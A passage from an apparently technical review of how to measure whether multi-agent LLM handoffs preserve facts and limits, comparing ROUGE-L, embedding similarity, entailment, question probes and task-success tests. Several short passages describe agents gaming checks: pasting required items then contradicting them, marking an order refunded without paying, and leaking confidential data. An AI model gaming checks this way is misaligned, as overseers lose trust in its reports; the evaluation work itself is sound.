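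Agreement between these averages is weak evidence about single texts, since any two measures that fall over the rounds will correlate. FActScore also misses omissions because it checks only the facts in the new text, so leaving out the lorry driver's fine would not count as an error.

### What newer models lose

Newer models can relay facts much more accurately. Zeng tested the 2026 model DeepSeek-v4-flash by having another copy answer twelve questions using only each message. After six handoffs, at least 97.3% of the answers were correct in every message format. The model with 1.5 billion parameters retained 61–82%, depending on the format.

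Zeng also counted how many facts survived word for word. With the stronger model, this count was 8.3 points too low for one format because the messages expressed the same facts differently. With the weaker model, it was 3–5 points too high for three formats, apparently because the messages kept names and numbers but attached them to the wrong things. For example, a message might name both the owner and the reviewer but swap their roles.

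Longer chains lose many details even with newer models. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through chains of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Of 26 items in the article, such as names, dates and percentages, an average of 8.8 survived. Yet the final text's embedding similarity to the original was still about 0.78, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. Comparing the final text with the original is therefore not enough if the score mostly reflects the topic.

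ROUGE-L would instead have understated how much was preserved. The final texts had about 50 words, so they could not have scored above 0.41 even if they had kept every important item.

Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps, after which the number of surviving items settled at about nine. Comparing step 60 with step 59 would probably have revealed little wrong. Hedges and claims were among the first items lost, with half of them disappearing after a single step, while the name of the city always survived. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports a related problem in medical texts, where repeated paraphrasing made a growing number of outputs sound more certain than the original. Embedding similarity is poorly suited to catching this, since changes such as "must" to "should" were among those that Frias's guard handled worst.

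*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long sequences of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. Even the leading models of the time, such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted 25% of the content on average after 20 interactions. If the damage had been spread evenly, each interaction would have left 98.6% of the remaining good content intact, so every step would have looked excellent on its own. The errors were instead sparse and severe, so many individual steps may have looked even better.

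### Summaries of summaries

Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, made it possible to compare several automatic scores on the same chains. Their dataset, TransTrace, contains 700 chains of summaries based on more than 200 paragraphs. In the main chains, five people or five runs of a model each wrote a 50–60-word summary of the previous text. The researchers then computed ROUGE, BERTScore and an entailment score (whether the summary follows from the original):

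| Who summarized | ROUGE with original | BERTScore with original | BERTScore with previous text | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Saba | 0.407 | 0.795 | 0.887 | 0.703 |
| LLaMA3 | 0.285 | 0.701 | 0.857 | 0.735 |
| People | 0.248 | 0.621 | 0.757 | 0.457 |
| GEMMA | 0.235 | 0.697 | 0.832 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.207 | 0.681 | 0.816 | 0.663 |
| Compound Beta | 0.143 | 0.626 | 0.794 | 0.822 |

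(The paper reports the fourth column as a "degradation rate", which is 1 minus the value here.)

The system with the lowest ROUGE had the highest entailment score. The rank correlation with entailment, calculated from this table, is about −0.09 for ROUGE and 0.37 for BERTScore, but neither figure is reliable with only six rows. Removing Compound Beta alone raises the correlation for ROUGE to 0.60. It isn't clear what Compound Beta is, because the paper's reference for it leads to a study of insurance risk.

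In the table, BERTScore is 0.09–0.17 lower against the original than against the previous text, so the step scores understate the total change for all six. But the six rank in the same order in both columns. Step scores may therefore be good enough for choosing between systems that do the same job, even when they are a poor guide to how much of the original survives.

Acharjee and colleagues also present an index of accumulated hallucinations, on which Compound Beta again comes first. The index and the entailment score add up to 1 in every row, apart from rounding, so the index is not independent support. Entailment is also an automatic score, and the study has no human ratings to show whether it or ROUGE was more accurate. Like FActScore, entailment can miss omissions. "Order 4417 is about a refund" follows from the refund instruction, but an agent that received only that sentence would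 not know what to do.

### The chain or the prompt?

A chain's losses depend partly on what the prompt asks for. Zeng told each agent to pass on the complete handoff, while Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for "the important parts". Their results probably differ partly because of these instructions and partly because one study used much longer chains.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of research that uses AI agents to simulate human societies, tests the effect of the prompt directly. The researchers repeated an earlier telephone-game experiment with 20 texts and chains of 15 GPT-3.5 agents. They divided the agents into three groups of 100 chains each. They told the first group to pass the message on "as accurately as possible", told the second to be as inaccurate as possible, and gave the third no instruction about accuracy. They measured fidelity with the cosine similarity of embeddings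 from the SimCSE encoder.

Without the accuracy instruction, similarity fell significantly faster. The number of handoffs and the model were the same, so the chain itself can't explain the difference. The paper concludes that the instruction had been hiding a natural tendency to distort messages. But "relay the message" is also a prompt, so the result doesn't show how a chain behaves without one. The paper's criticism of the instruction may be fair for an experiment about human rumors, but for a developer, asking for accuracy is a sensible design choice. Mohamed and colleagues likewise found that stricter translation prompts preserved more of the original.

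The study also found no significant difference in cosine similarity between agents given no accuracy instruction and agents told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079). The two groups may still have behaved differently. A deliberately false message can keep the topic and most of the words, so cosine similarity may have missed the difference between careless retelling and sabotage. Counting the facts that survived would have been a better test.

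### When the original is the wrong standard

Comparing every text with the original works best when the agents only have to pass it on. If they are supposed to add something, the score falls even when nothing is lost. Suppose a 100-word request passes through five agents, and each copies the text it receives and adds 100 words of useful work. The final text has 600 words and contains the whole request, but its ROUGE-L score against the request is only 200/700, or 0.29. Meanwhile, the scores between neighboring texts rise from 0.67 to 0.91 because each addition is a smaller share of a longer text, so neither trend measures the quality of the work.

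The same problem arises when the text changes its purpose. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that turn a report on a product's test results into an advertisement. The last agent polishes the advertisement without seeing the report. A good advertisement should look very different from a test report, so the researchers had GPT-5 compare the two using a fixed rubric instead of measuring their resemblance. They still needed to compare the advertisement with the original report because the agents might gradually drop its qualifications or exaggerate its results.

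Users can also change their minds. In one of Kotalawala and colleagues' conversations, the user starts with a tweet about recovery and resilience, then asks for a metaphor from nature. The model compares recovery to a tree growing through the seasons. If a later agent removed the tree, the text might move closer to the first version but no longer meet the user's latest request.

Corrections are the hardest case, because the original may be wrong. If Zeng's false name had been in the first message instead of entering at the third handoff, an agent would have scored higher on similarity to the original by copying the name than by correcting it. A chain may therefore need different standards for different parts of a text. If a reviewer has good reason to cancel the refund for order 4417, later agents should follow that decision but still take the order number from the original instruction.

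## Do the scores predict whether the next agent succeeds?

Nobody seems to have tested whether ROUGE-L or embedding similarity at a handoff predicts the next agent's success. Dhrif reported both similarity and success, but defined success partly by high similarity.

The closest tests come from research on prompt compression, in which software shortens the text that a model receives. In *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026), BERTScore stayed fairly high when a model worked from shortened prompts, but the share of math problems it answered correctly fell from 52.0% to 25.6%. In an example from *Entropy Gate* (2026), a very small model was reviewing code for security flaws. Harsher compression raised the similarity score for preserved vocabulary from 0.882 to 0.893, even though it deleted the code and the model replied with a request for it.

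A low similarity score can also be a false alarm. In *Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026), 46% of 146 pairs of texts had a cosine similarity of 0.70 or less, although average quality ratings with and without compression differed by only 2.3%.

*Beyond Perplexity* (2025) shows one way to properly test whether a score predicts success. It scored summaries of retrieved documents, grouped them by score and measured how accurately a model answered questions from each group. On one set of questions, perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is) had a correlation of 0.02 with accuracy, while the paper's own score reached 0.64. Researchers could test handoffs similarly by writing several for the same task, giving each to the same agent and checking whether those with higher similarity scores led to more successes. The handoffs would have to be for the same task because easy tasks might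 produce both high similarity and high success.

### Success as a test of the handoff

Context preservation means the next agent gets what it needs, so the most direct test is whether that agent can do its job. This test allows paraphrasing but penalizes the loss of details the agent can't work without, such as an order number it needs.

But success also depends on the receiving agent. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, point out that a strong agent may solve a task without any context by reconstructing what happened, while a weak one may fail even with a good handoff. They interrupted a coding agent at set points in 75 tasks and had another agent take over. Every successor received the partly edited files, and some also received the first agent's full log or notes about it.

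Across three successor agents, summary notes cut the median number of recorded actions and results by 30–46%, but raised the share of solved tasks by only 1.7–9.4 percentage points. Successors without notes often solved the task anyway, after repeating work the first agent had already done. A test that counts only successes would miss most of this repeated work.

Some successes also required little work, because at 61 of the 181 handoff points the files already contained a working solution and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points where work remained and no earlier feature was broken, successors without notes solved 13.6–23.6% of the tasks.

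Liu found a related problem with weaker models, which reached the goal too rarely for success rates to show much. The loss was clearer in a score for partial progress.

### When less context works better

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested handoffs between a cheap, weak model and an expensive, strong one. They used 500 real software problems and two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The second model always received the edited files. What varied was whether it also received the first model's full transcript, a summary or nothing. These are the percentages of problems solved, averaged over seven switching points:

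| What the second model received | Weak to strong, Claude | Weak to strong, GPT | Strong to weak, Claude | Strong to weak, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| No transcript or summary | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

Strong models did best without the weak model's transcript, perhaps because it would have led them to follow the weak model's mistakes. Weak models did worst without the strong model's transcript. With Claude, discarding the weak model's work and starting over with the strong model solved more problems (79.2%) than passing on the full transcript, and it cost less ($0.90 per problem instead of $1.61).

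Ganz and colleagues don't report text similarity, but the full transcript copies the upstream text exactly, so it would score 1.00 on both measures. In handoffs from a weak model to a strong one, the strong model succeeded less often with the full transcript than with no text, despite the highest possible similarity. This fits the definition of context preservation, since the strong model probably didn't need most of the weak model's reasoning. Even a perfect measure of how much text was kept could therefore predict success for handoffs in one direction and failure in the other.

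### What kind of context helps

In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) kept the length of the handoff constant and varied its form. Six models took over unfinished work in 1,039 tasks, given either the most recent part of the transcript verbatim or a "structured state" in which GPT-4.1 had organized the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

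In 300 of the tasks, the receiver had to identify the lines of code relevant to a software problem. The score combined precision and recall in the same way as F in ROUGE-L. Structured state raised the score for all six models, for example from 0.075 to 0.229 for GPT-5.4. Structured state also kept an average of 93.0% of the relevant file paths that the first agent had seen, while the recent transcript kept 12.6%.

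The other 739 tasks were synthetic. Receivers had to continue a conversation, handle a customer's order or report on unfinished coding work, and Li and colleagues checked each result against 8 to 17 requirements. GPT-5.4 also tried three other kinds of context:

| Context given to GPT-5.4 | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Summary in prose | 87.3% | 42.8% |
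| Recent transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| Correct target values | 98.3% | 85.3% |

Li and colleagues don't report text similarity either, but the recent transcript would almost certainly have had a higher ROUGE-L score than the structured state. Every word of the transcript comes from the history in its original order, so no structured state of the same length could score higher.

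GPT-5.4 failed at least one requirement in 42% of tasks even with the full history, so lost context can't explain those failures. In one order task, the handoff recorded that an address update was complete, but Qwen 3.5 Plus repeated the update and never submitted the final report. In tasks where both kinds of handoff clearly recorded a completed update, receivers with structured state repeated it in only 2 of 114 runs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) also found that models can have trouble using complete messages.

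The definition of success also affects which handoff looks better. Structured state raised the share of fully successful tasks for all six models. When Li and colleagues also required the reported order status to match in a particular field, structured state lowered that share for five of them. Most of those reversals were within the margin of error, but the original advantage had disappeared.

### Facts that survive without their limits

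*Facts Without Rules* provides the best evidence that a handoff can lose one kind of content and keep another. Wang and colleagues wrote 36 scenarios in areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each contained facts the next agent needed, sensitive information it didn't need, and boundary markers that limited how agents could use the information. An LLM judge compared each handoff with the original and rated every fact and marker as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0). The survival score is the average of these ratings.

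The paper's abstract reports that marker survival was about 0.80 in ordinary summaries and about 0.57 with a limit of 25 words. Those figures describe DeepSeek-R1-32B fairly well but hide differences between models:

| Model | Markers, no length limit | Markers, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.976 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.939 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

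With the 25-word limit, 25–39% of the markers disappeared completely, while the judge rated no facts absent. Facts were easier to keep than markers because almost every scenario had only one required fact but two markers. The original texts averaged 29 words, so a summarizer could have met the limit by cutting a few words, but DeepSeek's summaries were about 64% shorter than the originals.

Across 180 handoffs without the strict limit, the correlation between fact survival and marker survival was −0.04 for GPT-5-mini and 0.09 for DeepSeek. These low correlations are limited evidence because nearly all the facts survived, leaving little variation to correlate with marker survival. The drop in marker survival under the 25-word limit is more convincing. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 493 scenarios written by other researchers, where marker survival fell to 0.28 in short summaries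 while fact survival stayed at 0.95.

The judge agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 items, with a kappa of 0.74. But two of the paper's authors supplied those labels. The sample also came from handoffs without the strict limit, so the judge's accuracy on the shortest summaries is less certain.

Wang and colleagues also tested how the wording of a marker affects what the next agent reveals. They gave agents the same sensitive information with five levels of protection. A judge that recognized paraphrases counted these leaks in 48 outputs per model:

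| Wording of the marker | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 47 | 48 |
| "Use discretion" | 44 | 36 | 31 |
| A request to consider not disclosing it | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| A statement that it is confidential | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| An order not to disclose it | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The abstract gives lower leak rates for vague wording (73% for GPT-5-mini and 50% for DeepSeek) because they include only listed phrases and close variants. By either count, "use discretion" offered little protection. A handoff that replaces an explicit ban with this phrase still mentions privacy, but the next agent will probably reveal the information.

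Keeping every word doesn't guarantee protection either. Agents that read the original text with all its markers leaked in 20 of 48 cases with GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 with DeepSeek, compared with 2 and 1 for agents that received a handoff with an explicit marker. Leaks fell to zero for both models when each fact carried a list of the audiences allowed to see it, although the researchers had built those lists from the correct answers.

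### Why one number can't separate the two losses

Deleting "4417" from the refund instruction loses a fact, and deleting "not" reverses a limit, but both deletions give the same precision and recall, and a ROUGE-L of 0.96.

The problem grows with longer texts. Suppose an upstream text has 80 words of facts and 20 words of limits. A handoff that drops all the limits has a recall of 0.80, and so does one that drops a quarter of the facts. Embedding similarity might give them slightly different values, but a single value can't show which kind of content is missing. To find out, a developer has to measure facts and limits separately.

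### Counting the items that survive

The simplest alternative is to list what the next agent needs and check each item. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Context Preservation Score" as the number of required items that survive divided by the number that still apply. Dhrif's score has almost the same name but is an average ROUGE-L, and the two can give opposite results.

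For the refund, the list could have four items: the order number, the refund, the full amount and the ban on contact before Friday. This table compares item survival with ROUGE-L, and adds the answer that a careful reader of each text would give to the question "May I contact the customer on Wednesday?":

| Downstream text | ROUGE-L | Items kept | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Copy | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | No |
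| (b) Reversal, without "not" | 0.96 | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| (c) Faithful paraphrase | 0.15 | 4 of 4 | No |
| (d) Useful next step | 0.15 | 1 of 4 | The text doesn't say |
| (e) Unrelated task | 0.23 | 0 of 4 | The text doesn't say |

Item survival gives the paraphrase a high score and the hotel booking a low one. The reversal still scores 0.75, which would pass a threshold of 0.7, so a handoff that omits the ban should fail regardless of its score. Text (d) scores low, but this matters only if a later agent needs the missing items.

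The main drawback is that someone has to prepare the list for each task or type of task. Simple software can look for "4417", but recognizing "stay silent until Friday" takes a person or an LLM judge. The list also can't include needs that nobody foresaw. As a result, according to *Slipstream* (2026), agents that summarize their own work can reliably keep every fact they might need only by keeping nearly everything. An agent that knows the list can also game the score by pasting in all four items and then contradicting them.

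Some evidence suggests that item survival is related to success. In ten of Liu's games where handoffs were especially harmful, agents on the model gpt-6.1-sol averaged 1.65 out of 5 when each note was based on the previous one, and 3.47 when the writers could see the full record. In a set of twelve games that included these ten, 24% of facts were stated correctly in late notes in the first case and 47% in the second. This compares only two group averages, but the notes had the same length limit, so longer notes don't explain the difference.

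### Checking what follows from the text

An entailment model can check the same list by estimating whether each item follows from the downstream text. The developer writes each item as a sentence, such as "Nobody may contact the customer before Friday". Texts (a) and (c) imply this sentence, (b) contradicts it, and (d) and (e) do neither. The reverse test, whether the downstream text follows from the upstream text, would miss omissions.

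Once the sentences exist, checking each one takes little compute because a small model can do it. But the model may be wrong. In Frias's test on separately written examples, an entailment model did little better than chance. The model also can't detect that text (d) obeyed the ban by scheduling the note for Friday. And an agent might pass by quoting the original instruction and adding a contrary one further down, if the model detects only the quotation.

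### Asking the next agent questions

A developer can test whether the receiving model can find and understand the information by giving it only the handoff and asking which order to refund, how much to return and whether it may contact the customer on Wednesday. Liu used multiple-choice questions that included the option "the note does not say", which separates missing facts from wrong ones. Two models that read the notes agreed on 91.1% of 1,591 judgments, with a kappa of 0.81.

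This method requires questions, correct answers and one or more extra calls to a model for each handoff. It also needs a control for guessing, because a cautious model might refuse to contact the customer without having seen any ban. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) includes such a control by asking the same two-option question when the conversation never contained the instruction. If g is the share of correct answers without the instruction and p is the share after the handoff, a rough estimate of survival is

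survival = (p − g) / (1 − g)

If 70% of answers are correct by default and 85% are correct after the handoff, and agents always answer correctly when the instruction survives, then it survived in only about half of the cases.

An agent can game this test by keeping only the information needed to answer the questions. Yao (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, tested methods that select the sentences needed for a current question. For later questions, none was detectably better than deleting sentences at random. Developers should therefore hide some questions from the agent that writes the handoff. Even then, a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct behavior, because an agent reminded of a ban by the question might still overlook it while working.

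### Running the next agent

To test success on the refund, a developer would build a copy of the payment system, give the next agent each handoff and check what it did. The agent should refund order 4417 once, in full, and send nothing to the customer before Friday. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) lists what this kind of test requires: tasks that software can run, examples of successful runs, saved states from which an agent can continue, and an automatic check of the result, but no reference text.

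The test also needs controls. In *NavHarness* (2026), agents that had got stuck on a navigation task started again with a note. They succeeded in 56.1% of cases when the note described the failed attempt, 35.0% when it came from a different task and 31.7% when it was empty. Agents might therefore have achieved more than half of the 56.1% success rate without the right note, though the groups didn't contain exactly the same tasks.

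Running agents is expensive. Ganz and colleagues needed 58,000 runs and 36 billion tokens to compare their handoffs. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 55% takes about 1,560 runs for each kind of handoff, although fewer may be enough if both kinds are tested on the same tasks. Similar totals can also hide differences in which tasks were solved. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) reports that an agent solved 53 tasks with its full context and 52 with a compressed version. With the compressed version, it solved seven tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved.

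An agent can also succeed when an instruction has been lost. An agent that only issues refunds would succeed with text (b), because contacting customers isn't part of its job. The reversed instruction would cause harm later, when another agent read it. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini completed 99.7% of its tasks but leaked sensitive information in 58 of 288 outputs. An agent can exploit an incomplete success check, for example by marking an order as refunded without returning the money.

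*Topological Coherence for Self-evolving Multi-agent Systems* (2026) combines several of these tests. It counts a handoff as successful only if the next agent received the current version of all the required material, explicitly used it and then passed an automatic check of its work. This rules out many lucky successes but takes at least as much preparation as an ordinary test of success.

### Similarity as a cheap screen

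The best argument for ROUGE-L and embedding similarity is that they need no list, questions or copy of the payment system. They can score every handoff in a working system, and they give the same result each time with the same software and settings. If the average score suddenly changes after an update, developers have a reason to look at some examples. A score of exactly 1.00 can also reveal an agent that has only repeated its input.

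The scores may also catch a complete change of topic, although ROUGE-L does this poorly in short texts, as the hotel booking example shows. Embedding similarity with a low threshold should do better.

AI Evals FAQ's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), on engineer Hamel Husain's website, describes generic similarity metrics as "not useful for evaluating LLM outputs in most AI applications". It recommends studying an application's actual errors and writing pass-or-fail checks for them. For example, simple code can check whether a real estate assistant has offered a viewing that isn't available, which a similarity score wouldn't detect. The FAQ makes exceptions for search and for measuring the diversity of outputs. This advice comes from experience, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the evidence from handoffs, where the serious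 errors are often specific and small.

Screening handoffs by score can still save work if developers use it only to decide what to examine first. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 handoffs switch to the wrong topic and 50 others drop a ban on some action. A low threshold might flag 9 of the 10, along with 20 good handoffs, so a person would have to read only 29 texts. But most of the 50 would pass because they are still about the right topic. To find them, developers would have to check every handoff separately for the ban, including those with high scores.
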